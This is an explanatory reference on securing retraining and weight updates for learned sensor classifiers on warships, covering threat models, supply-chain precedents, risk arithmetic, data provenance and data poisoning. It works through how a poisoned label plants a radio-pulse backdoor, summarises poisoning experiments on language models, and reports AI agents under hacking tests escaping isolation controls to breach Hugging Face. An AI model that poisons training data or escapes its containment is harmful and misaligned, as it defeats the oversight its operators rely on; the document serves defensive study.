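# Securing updates to AI systems on warships over a thirty-year service life

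## What updating a learned model on a warship involves

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from recorded examples. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers fit those examples. Navies are now adding such models to the radars, sonars and cameras of warships, mostly to sort contacts (objects the sensors detect).

A model's training data goes out of date. A model trained on few examples of small attack drones, for instance, will probably do badly at recognising them. Engineers then have to retrain it by adjusting or relearning its numbers with newer recordings, and install the result on ships already in service. Below, an update means a new set of those numbers with any code and settings it needs. A frigate or destroyer may serve for thirty years or more and receive hundreds of updates, any of which can introduce a mistake or let in an attacker.

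### Where learned models sit in a combat system

A combat system connects a ship's sensors to its weapons. Software called the combat management system merges reports from radar, sonar, cameras and radio receivers into tracks, which are running records of each contact's position and movement. It also helps the crew decide what each contact is, how dangerous it is and which weapon to use against it. This takes a lot of computing. The FDI, a new class of French frigate, carries two redundant data centres, according to Naval Group's *[FDI] Smart, Sharp and Rational* (2026). The builder put one in a single block with most of the sensors and the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship.

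Learned models can work at several points along this chain. In Aegis, the combat system of most American destroyers, they help the radar distinguish real threats from other tracks, according to Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026). SensorMAX, a retrainable sonar model, does similar work on underwater sound. Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated it with the U.S. Navy during the RIMPAC exercise in the summer of 2026, although there it served an aircrew rather than a ship's crew. Other models analyze camera images for the officers on the bridge. The seriousness of an error depends on where the model is used. If a model mislabels a fishing boat on a bridge display, the lookout has to look again, but if one drops an incoming missile from the list of threats, the ship may be lost.

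### Why new weights differ from a code patch

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development*, by Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar, describes the most common kind of neural network as many small units arranged in layers. Each unit combines a set of input values into one output and passes it to the next layer. Numbers called weights, which are learned in training, set how much each input counts.

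An invented model with only three weights is enough to show what retraining does. It scores an aircraft by its speed in hundreds of knots and its height in thousands of feet, and it raises an alarm when the score is above zero:

score = 2 × speed − 1 × height − 5

A missile at 500 knots and 100 feet scores 4.9, and the alarm sounds. A drone at 100 knots and 1,000 feet scores −4 and passes unremarked. Engineers then retrain the model with recordings of drones, and the weights come out differently:

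score = 1 × speed − 0.5 × height − 0.2

The drone now scores 0.3 and the missile 4.75, so the model catches both. But the three new numbers, none of which is specific to helicopters, also raise the score of a friendly helicopter at 120 knots and 500 feet from −3.1 to 0.75, which sets off the alarm. Engineers call this a negative flip, a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

Anyone can find the problem by hand in a model with three weights. Even a modest network, with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and five possible answers, has 12,705 weights. At four bytes each they fill about 51 kilobytes, less than most photographs, and retraining can change every one of them.

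Ordinary code is easier to review than a model's weights. A colleague can read the lines a patch changes and reason about which contacts they affect, although patches have side effects too. Comparing the old and new weight files shows thousands of small numerical differences, but not which contacts the ship will now treat differently. Engineers have to find that out by running both models on recorded contacts. They face the same difficulty if somebody altered the weights on purpose.

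### The Aegis weights files

Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, published an account of such updates on 23 April 2026. The company is describing its own product, and its claims about speed in particular are supported only by its own statements.

After a mission, data from the ship goes to Lockheed Martin's AI centre ashore. Specialists there analyse it with learning algorithms and use the results to produce new "weights" files for the combat system. The updated system can, for example, separate threats from other tracks more reliably. Lockheed Martin says the whole process used to take months and now takes days or even hours. It also says that processing the data, which took weeks by hand, now takes hours. The second figure covers only the work ashore, so the whole process probably takes hours only in the fastest cases.

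Updating only the model's weights saves time mostly because the code does not change. A new version of the Aegis software needs extensive certification and testing, because a fault or a security hole could disable a ship in combat. New weights run on software that the Navy has already certified, and Lockheed Martin says that automated tests, based on decades of performance data, check the result. This is a reasonable way to save months, but new weights still change how the ship behaves, so confidence in its behaviour now depends largely on how good the automated tests are. Lockheed Martin gives no pass mark for these tests and does not say who in the Navy approves new weights.

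The company also writes that Aegis "learns from every mission", though by its own description the learning happens afterwards and ashore, where people handle the data. Lockheed Martin and the Navy want to move the processing onto the ship with a kit of extra processors, which is still in development. This would bring learning close to real time, but it would also leave less time to examine new weights before the ship relies on them.

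### Other ships in service

The U.S. Navy is adding a separate learned system to five destroyers of the Arleigh Burke class, which makes up most of its large surface combatants. The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify nearby vessels, and warns the bridge of those on a dangerous course, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). Its supplier, Applied Intuition, earlier built the Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK), which gathered thousands of hours of recordings aboard ships but ran no production model there. John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, said DECK turns ships into "learning systems, not static platforms", according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026).

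Applied Intuition says that, with the new system, ships will send useful clips ashore when bandwidth and security conditions allow and receive retrained models over the air while at sea, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers*. The company announced the contract only in October 2026, so this account describes a plan.

The French Navy has taken a different approach to ships not designed for learned models. It installs an on-board data hub (*data hub embarqué*), a set of computers that combines data previously kept in separate systems and runs decision aids on it. According to the navy's *Stratégie d’Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025), it designed and built a prototype and put it on several combat ships in little more than two years. The navy plans to drop the hub once it has rebuilt the ships' own computing around shared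 data. In February 2026, the helicopter carrier *Tonnerre* took a hub to sea for the exercise Orion 26, and a reserve officer from the navy's digital and cyber unit sailed with it for a month to operate and develop the tool, according to Cols Bleus' *L'Hebdomadaire n° 7* (2026).

### Ships, computers, software and threats

These systems go into ships that serve for decades. The Congressional Budget Office's *Maintenance Delays for Conventional Navy Ships* (2025) projects that Arleigh Burke destroyers will spend more than nine years of their planned 35- or 40-year lives in maintenance. The destroyers' average age rose from 10 years in 2011 to 20 in 2024. Planned service lives can also be extended. The U.S. Navy's *SECNAV Announces Service Life Extensions for 12 Destroyers* (2024) adds a combined 48 ship-years to the lives of twelve of the oldest.

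Britain's Type 23 frigates had a design life of 18 years, according to a Ministry of Defence statement to Parliament (Quin, 2020, *Type 23 Frigates*). Many are now in their fourth decade, and the UK Defence Journal reports that the last will leave service by 2033. A navy that plans its update process around a ship's design life may therefore have to keep it running for nearly twice as long.

Figures for how often navies replace shipboard computers are hard to find, but major hardware work on a single ship can be spread over four years or more. According to The Vanguard USA's *USS Pinckney begins first SPY-6(V)4 destroyer radar refit* (2026), the American destroyer USS *Pinckney* received a new electronic warfare suite in a first yard period that ended in 2024 and is now back in the yard for a new radar and a newer version of Aegis, with completion due by September 2028.

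In May 2026, Lockheed Martin delivered the first release of the Integrated Combat System, a common software base for the Navy's surface ships, and said that updates and certifications would follow every six months (Lockheed Martin, 2026). At that rate, a ship would receive sixty releases in thirty years.

Nobody can give a comparable interval for threats, since an opponent chooses when to change tactics, but navies do state how fast they want to respond. The Marine nationale wants to turn a need that sailors report into a small working program within a few days, and to adapt decision aids during a mission. Even a six-month cycle is slow by that standard, though it is shorter than some voyages. The *Pinckney*'s last deployment lasted eight and a half months, long enough for a threat to appear and for the matching update to fall due before the ship came home.

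### The steps of an update

Navies already describe this work as a cycle. The U.S. Navy's 2026 data strategy divides it into five stages, according to MeriTalk: collecting data, transporting it, classifying it and controlling access, developing analytics, and testing and using the result. The French version has four steps: collecting, labelling, exploiting and distributing. Both are broad enough to cover almost any use of data. A finer division is more useful for a learned model on a warship, because separate people and machines handle each step and each step can fail in its own way.

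1. The ship records sensor data and, where the crew knows it, what each contact turned out to be.
2. The data travels ashore. Engineers check and label it and keep its provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it. They also look for signs of poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
3. Engineers retrain the model and obtain new weights.
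4. Testers compare the new model with the old one and count the negative flips. They also search for a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.
5. The release authority, the person or group entitled to approve an update for use on ships, decides whether to accept it. Approval takes the form of a digital signature, proof that the holder of a secret key endorsed exactly this file. The signature covers a manifest, which lists every file in the update with its version and its hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file changes.
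6. The update travels to the ship, over a radio or satellite link or on a physical disk or drive.
7. The ship's computers check the signature and the hashes, and the crew installs the update at a moment when the ship can spare the model.
8. The crew and engineers ashore monitor the model's performance and watch for drift, a change in the incoming data that makes the model's training less relevant.
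9. If the new model does badly, the crew carries out a rollback, a return to an earlier version.

The recordings from step 8 then become the raw material for the next round.

### Integrity, authenticity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers use four words for what they are trying to protect along this path, and it is easy to blur them.

Data or a file has integrity if nobody has altered it without permission and no accident has damaged it. If a faulty drive corrupts a few hundred weights on the way to a frigate, the file has lost its integrity even though no enemy was involved.

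Authenticity means that a file comes from the source it names. An intact file can still be a forgery, because an opponent could build a weights file and label it as the work of the navy's software centre.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. Sonar recordings sent ashore may show where a ship has been and how far away it can detect a submarine. Stolen weights would let an opponent test decoys in private against a copy of the model until one worked.

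Availability means that a system works when the crew needs it. An update that leaves the contact classifier unable to restart during a missile attack is a failure of availability, even if the update file is genuine.

These aims can conflict. Refusing every update it cannot verify protects a ship from forgeries, but if its own checking equipment is faulty, the ship may sail for months with a model that misses a new drone. A file can also meet all four aims and still contain a bad model, because a signature proves only who approved the weights. Testing is needed to establish whether the model can tell a drone from a helicopter.

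### The example frigate

Navies do not publish some of the numbers needed for the calculations in later sections, so those calculations use an invented ship, the example frigate. It carries one learned model, a contact classifier, and receives an update every month for thirty years, or 12 × 30 = 360 updates. The monthly rate is an assumption that falls between the six-month software cycle and the days or hours that Lockheed Martin claims for Aegis weights.

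The Congressional Budget Office projects that American destroyers will spend roughly a quarter of their lives in maintenance. If the frigate did the same, about 90 of the 360 updates would fall due while it was in a shipyard. Eight or nine would fall due during a single deployment as long as the *Pinckney*'s.

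## Where an update can be compromised, and how the risk adds up

Each of the example frigate's 360 updates goes through nine steps, which gives an attacker 3,240 openings over thirty years. No navy can guard them all equally well. Security engineers decide where to focus by drawing up a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, how they could do it and what they would gain.

### Drawing up a threat model

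*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual questions about who might want to abuse the system, what capabilities they have, how they might do it and how large the overall risk is. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues base their advice on trying to break machine-learning products with millions of users. Attack techniques have changed since 2020, but the questions still apply.

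Computer security has long used the term "work factor" for the effort an attack demands. Perfect protection is usually impossible, so a defender tries to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. A useful threat model therefore records both what an attacker needs and what the attacker gains.

An enemy might want the frigate's classifier to mistake attack drones for seabirds. It could fly drones near the frigate in peacetime, slowly and in loose flocks, and hope that engineers label the recordings as birds. This requires no access to any computer, but the enemy cannot control which recordings the engineers keep. A bribed technician could change the labels more reliably, but might get caught. The enemy could also alter the weights directly, but would first have to break into the retraining computers. All three routes give the enemy the same result, so the navy should first defend against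 the one that takes the least effort and risk.

The table below considers four kinds of attacker. An enemy at sea can affect what the ship's sensors and radios receive. An insider misuses legitimate access, perhaps under pressure. A supplier provides software, data or equipment and may be dishonest or, more probably, the victim of a break-in. An intruder in the cloud has broken into the remote computers where engineers store data and retrain models. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which seven partner agencies endorsed, covers many of the same risks for civilian organisations. The table's entries are possible attacks inferred from the update process, not reports of actual ones.

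| Step | Who could interfere | What they would need | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recording at sea | Enemy at sea | Decoys or unusual manoeuvres within range of the ship's sensors | Misleading examples in the next round of training |
| 2. Moving, checking and labelling data | Insider, supplier of labelling services | Permission to edit recordings or labels | A model that misreads one chosen type of contact, or copies of secret recordings |
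| 3. Retraining | Intruder in the cloud, supplier of software or ready-made models | A stolen login, or a product that the engineers import | Control of the weights, including a backdoor |
| 4. Testing | Insider, intruder in the cloud | Access to the test recordings or the results | A pass for a bad model |
| 5. Approval | Insider, intruder in the signing system | The secret key, or a way to swap files just before signing | A malicious file that every ship accepts as genuine |
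| 6. Delivery | Enemy at sea, insider who handles the drive | A jammer, or a few minutes with the drive | A delay that leaves the ship with an old model, or a copy of the weights |
| 7. Installation | Insider aboard, supplier's technician | Access to the ship's computers | A way around the checks on one ship |
| 8. Monitoring | Enemy at sea, insider | Patience to keep a trigger unused, or access to the logs | More time before anyone notices a bad model |
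| 9. Rollback | Insider, intruder ashore | Control of the stored versions, or a convincing false alarm | A return to an old model with a known weakness |

Interfering in the first four steps is especially useful to an attacker, because the release authority then signs the malicious file. The ship should refuse any file altered after signing, so someone who intercepts the update on its way to the ship can do little more than delay or copy it, unless they also hold the signing key.

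A compromised update can do more than cause wrong classifications. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can add ordinary malicious code to a model's file, so that the code runs when a computer loads the model. They can also hide pieces of such code among the model's weights while the model still performs as expected. Testing the classifier's accuracy would miss both attacks, and the code might reach other parts of the combat system.

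Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often lay in the programmed logic that combined the outputs of several models. The frigate's threat model should therefore cover how a wrong answer could pass from the classifier, through the tracks and the threat list, to the choice of weapon.

### Three civilian precedents

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sells software for managing computer networks. Intruders entered its network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the audit office of the U.S. Congress. They first inserted test code, then from February 2020 put malicious code into a file included in several updates. Customers could download those updates from late March to early June. The file was signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise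 of Government Agencies*, an alert from the American civilian cybersecurity agency. The U.S. government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The malicious file stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation, so a one-week trial after each installation would have revealed nothing. A security firm found the first evidence in November 2020, some 22 months after the break-in. In that time the frigate, updated monthly, would have received about 22 updates from a compromised supplier.

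According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the attack on XZ Utils, a free compression tool in many Linux systems, began in October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless correction. Other correspondents, who were probably invented, complained to the volunteer maintainer about slow progress and urged him to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a release with hidden code that would let the attacker run commands on other people's computers, and a second followed in March.

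The attacker hid part of this code in binary test files, which, like a file of weights, reviewers could not read as they would source code. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explains that he found the code by investigating odd symptoms, such as logins that used too much processing power. (Software engineers call any hidden way into a system a backdoor, whether or not it involves a model.) Altered weights would probably not increase processing in this way, since an ordinary neural network does the same amount of calculation whatever its weights are.

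Jia Tan spent about 28 months earning the trust of the XZ Utils project before planting a backdoor in its software. A thirty-year service life is long enough for a dozen attempts of that length, and the staff and subcontractors who maintain a ship's models will change many times during it.

The third case happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and training data. The intrusion began in the computers that process datasets and reached some internal data and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). AI agents carried out the whole intrusion. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed that its own models were involved. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities, and the agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They were active at Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but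 OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of a malicious release does not prove the intruder could not have made one. A navy that starts from a publicly shared model would have to determine for itself whether the intruder had that ability.

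The case also fits the table poorly, because the table's four kinds of attacker are all people or organisations with a motive, and no one had ordered an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face adds that autonomous tools make a broad, patient campaign easier to run. If so, the work factor falls for many of the table's entries at once, and a threat model written in 2026 may understate the risk by 2036.

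All three cases come from civilian software, and in two of them the attacked product contained no learned model. The Australian guidance includes no naval case either. Public sources do not reliably show whether a warship has ever run a compromised model, because a navy that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### The chance of at least one compromised update

Let p be the chance that an update reaches the ship compromised and nobody notices. Assume for now that p never changes and that what happens to one update has no effect on the others. Each update is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n updates are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is compromised is what remains:

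1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has published a value of p for a naval update process, so the table uses three assumed values. It compares the frigate's 360 monthly updates with 60 six-monthly ones.

| Chance per update (p) | At least one in 60 updates | At least one in 360 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 30% |
| 1% | 45% | 97% |

A process that lets through one bad update in a thousand leaves the frigate with a 30% chance of receiving at least one. To bring that chance down to 1%, the navy would need to cut the rate to about one in 36,000.

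The navy could not confirm such a figure from experience. Even if all 360 updates proved clean, a p as high as 0.83% would still produce that record one time in twenty. And since p covers only compromises that nobody notices, the navy could not be sure the record was clean.

Risk also accumulates within a single update. If each of the nine steps had a 1 in 9,000 chance of letting a compromise through, p would be about 0.1%. If eight steps were perfect and the ninth failed once in a hundred times, p would be 1%, and spending more on the other eight would not reduce it.

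### Why the updates are not independent

In both SolarWinds and XZ Utils, one successful intrusion affected several releases. An attacker who has a stolen login or a trusted job can use it again next month. If engineers retrain a model from last month's weights, a backdoor in those weights may also survive into the new model.

Suppose, for example, that attackers get into the frigate's update process in 1% of years and taint all twelve updates of that year. The average number of bad updates over thirty years is 3.6, the same as with a 1% chance for each separate update. But the chance that the ship ever receives one is now 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%, instead of 97%, and a ship that does receive one runs compromised models for a whole year. The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of a compromise in this case and doesn't show how long it would last.

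The value of p will also change over the thirty years. It falls when the navy learns from an incident or closes a weakness, and rises when experienced staff leave or attackers get better tools. Attackers may also learn from failed attempts. Evtimov and colleagues seldom saw an attack succeed on the first attempt, even when the attackers knew the system thoroughly. A process that lets attackers keep trying without raising an alarm therefore loses much of its protection.

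### One update for a whole class of ships

Navies build ships in classes that share a design, and retraining and testing one model for the whole class is cheaper. Suppose there are ten frigates like the example and p is 0.1%. If all ten install the same updates, the chance that the class receives a bad one within thirty years is still 30%, but a bad update gives every ship the same flaw in the same month.

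If each of the ten ships had its own team making its updates, and the risks were independent, there would be 3,600 updates and a 97% chance that at least one ship received a compromised one. The average number of compromised installations would still be 3.6, but they would almost always affect one ship at a time, and the other nine could still fight.

Ten separate teams would be expensive, and each would probably be weaker than one well-funded team, so a shared update may still be the better choice. But sharing also makes an attack more attractive, because the same effort reaches ten ships. The attacker does not have to use that access on every ship. According to GAO, SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update and that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. Similarly, an enemy might leave a backdoor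 unused on nine frigates and trigger it only on the one escorting an aircraft carrier.

### How often to update

Updating the frigate's model less often could reduce these risks, but the model would become outdated, and an outdated model can lead to the loss of a ship just as a malicious one can. A simple calculation shows the trade-off.

Let L be the average loss to expect from making one update: the chance of a compromise multiplied by the harm it would do, plus a similar allowance for innocent mistakes. Staleness costs nothing on the day of an update and then grows steadily, so that a model t months old costs the ship c × t per month. Over an interval of T months, staleness adds up to c × T²/2. Adding L and dividing by T gives the average cost per month:

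L/T + c × T/2

The first part shrinks as the interval grows, while the second part increases. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2L/c)

With L = 1 and c = 0.5 per month squared, the best interval is √4, or two months, which gives an average loss of 1.00 a month. The average loss would be 1.25 with monthly updates, 1.08 with an update every three months and 1.67 with one every six months. Missing the best interval by a month therefore adds fairly little to the loss. Because the best interval grows with the square root of L, making updates four times safer justifies issuing them only twice as often.

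These values are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how bad a compromise would be. If p is 0.1% and L consists entirely of the risk of compromise, then L = 1 means a compromised update does 1,000 units of harm. By the same formula, leaving a model unchanged for 63 months does equal harm. Someone who thinks the navy could lose several ships to a compromise might put the harm at 100,000 units. L would then be 100 and the best interval 20 months.

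The least realistic assumption is that c × t grows steadily. A model may work well for a year and then become dangerous within a week, when an opponent fields a new drone. A navy would therefore do better with a slow routine schedule and the ability to make urgent updates outside it than with a fixed interval alone. L will also vary. Hurried testing raises it, but a long wait means that each update changes more at once, which probably produces more negative flips.

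The calculation also assumes that a bad update does the same total harm however long it stays on the ship. Suppose instead that it does harm h every month until the next update replaces it. The expected loss per update is then p × h × T, so the expected loss per month is p × h, whatever the interval. Frequent updates would bring more bad models aboard but remove each one sooner, so the risk of compromise would no longer be a reason to delay updates. This holds only if the next update is clean, which an attacker with lasting access can prevent.

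Finally, an average gives a small, certain loss the same weight as a remote chance of losing several frigates, and a navy with only ten may reasonably fear the second far more. Peacetime averages also mislead because the opponent chooses when to strike. It would probably save a backdoor for the first days of a war, when it would also introduce weapons new to the frigate's model.

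## Collecting and checking the data for retraining

Suppose the example frigate's radar and cameras follow a small drone for ninety seconds. Engineers may want that recording for the next retraining, but it will pass through several computers and many people before it reaches them. They need to know that nobody altered it on the way, which cryptography can largely establish. They also need to know that the scene was what it appeared to be, and cryptography can't show whether an enemy staged it.

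### Recording at sea

DECK, the American prototype for collecting training data at sea, is the naval system with the most public documentation. Its supplier, Applied Intuition (2026), announced the first delivery in March 2026. By the company's account, DECK uses the ship's own sensors to detect, classify and record contacts, and it manages the limited satellite bandwidth, while selection of recordings and retraining happen elsewhere. In DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development*, a company manager called the programme "relatively nascent". According to Naval Today, the successor system for five destroyers will also write machine-readable records of surface contacts, so the fleet will depend less on notes that sailors copy from paper logs.

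In March the supplier described DECK as classifying contacts in real time, but in October, The Vanguard USA reports, it said that the prototype had run no production AI on the ships. Perhaps the classification was only experimental. The discrepancy matters for retraining because a model's guesses can easily end up as labels. If engineers accept the name that onboard software gives each contact, the next model will learn the old model's mistakes as facts.

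Bandwidth also limits which footage is available for retraining while the ship is at sea. Suppose the frigate has four cameras, each producing 5 megabits a second. One day of recording fills 216 gigabytes, and a satellite link with 2 megabits a second to spare would need ten days to send it. The ship can therefore send about a tenth of what it records and must keep the rest on drives until it reaches port. If the software sends only clips in which the current model found something, it will leave out the drones that the model missed, which are the ones the engineers most need. Adding a random sample of the remaining footage would catch some of them.

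The recorder should protect each file right after writing it. It can compute the file's hash, add the time, the ship's position and the sensor's settings, and sign all of this with a secret key held in a tamper-resistant chip. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, a missing entry shows up as a break in the chain.

Hashes are small enough to send ashore immediately. With one file per camera per minute, the frigate would produce 5,760 hashes a day, or about 184 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. The engineers would have the hashes months before the drives arrived, so they could detect any change made to a drive in between. Neither DefenseScoop nor Naval Today mentions whether DECK hashes or signs its recordings, and the Navy may have reasons not to discuss it.

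### From the drive to the archive

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on the next steps. The American National Security Agency wrote it with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is for organisations in general, including defence contractors, and does not discuss ships. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand publication of the Australian-led guidance on suppliers, adds advice on receiving data from outside.

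NCSC-NZ recommends that organisations quarantine outside data on dedicated, isolated machines, scan it for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. The navy should do the same with a drive from its own frigate, because technicians and visitors may have had access to it for months. It should also protect the computers that process the recordings, since the Hugging Face intrusion began on machines of that kind.

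In quarantine, software recomputes each hash and compares it with the one the ship sent. Engineers then review the contents for faults, many of which will be accidental. The NSA gives the example of a measurement that changes from miles to kilometres. If a new release of radar software did this to ranges in nautical miles, every contact would appear 1.85 times as far away. A ninety-second clip of one drone at 25 frames a second contains 2,250 almost identical pictures, and a model that trains on all of them may learn that drone too well and others badly. Engineers also have to keep all the pictures from one encounter together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the test will include pictures nearly identical to those used in training, and the model's score will be too high.

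Recordings that pass the review go into an append-only archive, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone overwrite old ones. The NSA advises data owners to digitally sign the original data and to have anyone who changes it sign the change. If an engineer crops a picture, the cropped version becomes a new entry beside the original. Before each training run, software checks the archive's certificate, and if the check fails, the engineers should stop the run and audit the whole archive.

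If the navy learns in year twelve that a technician took bribes in year nine, it can use these records to list the recordings he handled and the updates that used them. The NSA also recommends signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, which is sensible for recordings that someone may need to verify in the 2050s.

### Labelling the contacts

The recording of the drone also needs a label identifying what it shows. Sailors who watched the contact often know more about it than an analyst who sees the clip months later. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation by a former naval officer in Finland, argues that data is the main constraint on military AI and calls for ways for operators to give feedback and annotate what they see. Careful labelling cannot fix poor sensor data, though, and one of the dissertation's studies, on sonar images, found that this was why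 models failed.

Merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio through the Automatic Identification System, which makes it an easy source of labels, but some ships report a false identity. *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Rowe, 2023), a project at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, used broadcasts from American coastal waters to try to identify these ships.

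Each label in the training data should be a separate signed entry that records who assigned it and on what evidence, since "drone, confirmed from wreckage" is more reliable than "drone, judged from a camera at four miles". If two analysts label a contact independently, an enemy has to bribe both to falsify the label. This doubles the work, so a navy would probably reserve it for contacts that could be threats.

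### What a hash cannot show

NCSC-NZ warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source, so they do not reveal changes made before the source published it. For a warship, the problem can start even earlier, during recording, because the enemy may be part of the scene. The table lists three things that can go wrong with the drone recording.

| Problem | Example | Does the hash reveal it? | What else might reveal it |
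|---|---|---|---|
| Altered file | An intruder erases the drone from the stored recording | Yes, if the recorder hashed the file first | A copy still aboard the ship |
| False label | A bribed analyst marks the drone as a seabird | No, unless the analyst overwrites an earlier signed label | A second analyst's label |
| Staged scene | An enemy flies drones slowly and in flocks so that they look like seabirds | No, because the file is a true record of what the sensors received | Other sensors, other ships or later intelligence |

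The press has reported that American destroyers now collect training data, which gives an enemy a reason to stage misleading behavior for them to record. Rowe mentions several ways to do this, including sending fake signals from the enemy's transmitters, and warns that a model trained on such data can learn false rules about the enemy. But staging also exposes the enemy's real drones to observation, and analysts may not draw the conclusion the enemy intended.

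The NSA suggests, as a rule of thumb, that slow changes in the data are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be poisoning. This rule is reasonable for a company facing criminals who want quick results, but it is weaker against a hostile navy, which can stage a few scenes a year for a decade and so change the data slowly.

For data from the web, the NSA recommends checking that sources agree, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. At sea, the equivalent would be to accept a flock of seabirds as genuine only if the radar, an infrared camera and perhaps a second ship all indicate birds. An enemy would then have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once.

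### How poisoning works

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of attack by their goal. An untargeted attack makes the model worse overall. A targeted attack makes the model fail on chosen cases, such as one type of drone, while it still does well on the rest. A backdoor attack makes the model fail only when a trigger is present.

The small model from the beginning of this reference can show how a backdoor gets in. After retraining, it scored an aircraft as 1 × speed − 0.5 × height − 0.2 and raised an alarm above zero. The model could also have a fourth number, a weight for a particular radio pulse, which is multiplied by 1 if the ship receives the pulse and by 0 if it does not. No ordinary aircraft sends this pulse, so the weight has stayed at zero. The drone at 100 knots and 1,000 feet still scores 0.3.

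In this example, when the model raises a false alarm, training subtracts 0.1 times each input from that input's weight and 0.1 from the constant at the end. When the model misses a threat, training adds the same amounts.

1. The enemy gets a recording into the training set in which the drone sends the pulse and the label says "harmless". The model scores it 0.3 and raises an alarm, which the procedure counts as a mistake. The speed weight falls to 0.9, the height weight to −0.6, the constant to −0.3 and the pulse weight to −0.1.
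2. The procedure moves on to a clean recording of the same drone, without the pulse and with the label "threat". This now scores exactly 0, so the model misses it. The corrections restore the speed weight, the height weight and the constant, but the pulse weight stays at −0.1, because its input is 0 and 0.1 times 0 is nothing.
3. The same thing happens twice more, and the pulse weight reaches −0.3.

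A drone that sends the pulse now scores 0 and passes without an alarm. Every aircraft that doesn't send it gets exactly the same score as before, so a test on ordinary recordings would show nothing wrong. Training on a million more clean recordings would not repair the model either, because none of them contains the pulse, so they can't change the weight the model gives it.

In real networks, weights affect many inputs at once, but there are often far more weights than the task requires, which leaves room for hidden rules. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that in linear models with such spare capacity, a pattern chosen at random will probably work as a trigger. An enemy would still have to find a trigger that its drones can produce and the frigate's sensors can detect.

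### What experiments have found

The largest test of how many poisoned examples an attacker needs was done on language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

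The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The measure of success was how unpredictable the text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on this scale meant visible damage, and the poisoned models ended above 200.

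Retraining the frigate's classifier from existing weights is closer to Souly and colleagues' experiments on fine-tuning, in which engineers adjust a finished model with a smaller set of examples. The researchers taught a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. When they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. The model otherwise behaved normally.

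This finding casts doubt on the NSA's advice, given five months earlier, to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if there were few of them. In these experiments, a hundred times more clean data made little difference. Training on clean data after the poisoned data had more effect, and slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. The frigate's monthly retraining might therefore weaken an old backdoor, but a navy could not count on it.

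The figure of 250 should not be applied to radar contacts. A poisoned document contained 1,680 word fragments on average, hundreds of which taught the model the bad behaviour, while a radar contact usually carries a single label. That suggests an attacker would need more contacts than documents. But engineers often train a small classifier on the same data many times, so each poisoned contact counts repeatedly, whereas the fine-tuning experiments used each example once. Anthropic also stresses that the study used simple backdoors with low stakes. The warning against judging safety by percentages probably still applies. In an archive of 100,000 contacts, 250 poisoned ones would be only 0.25%, and doubling the archive might not help.

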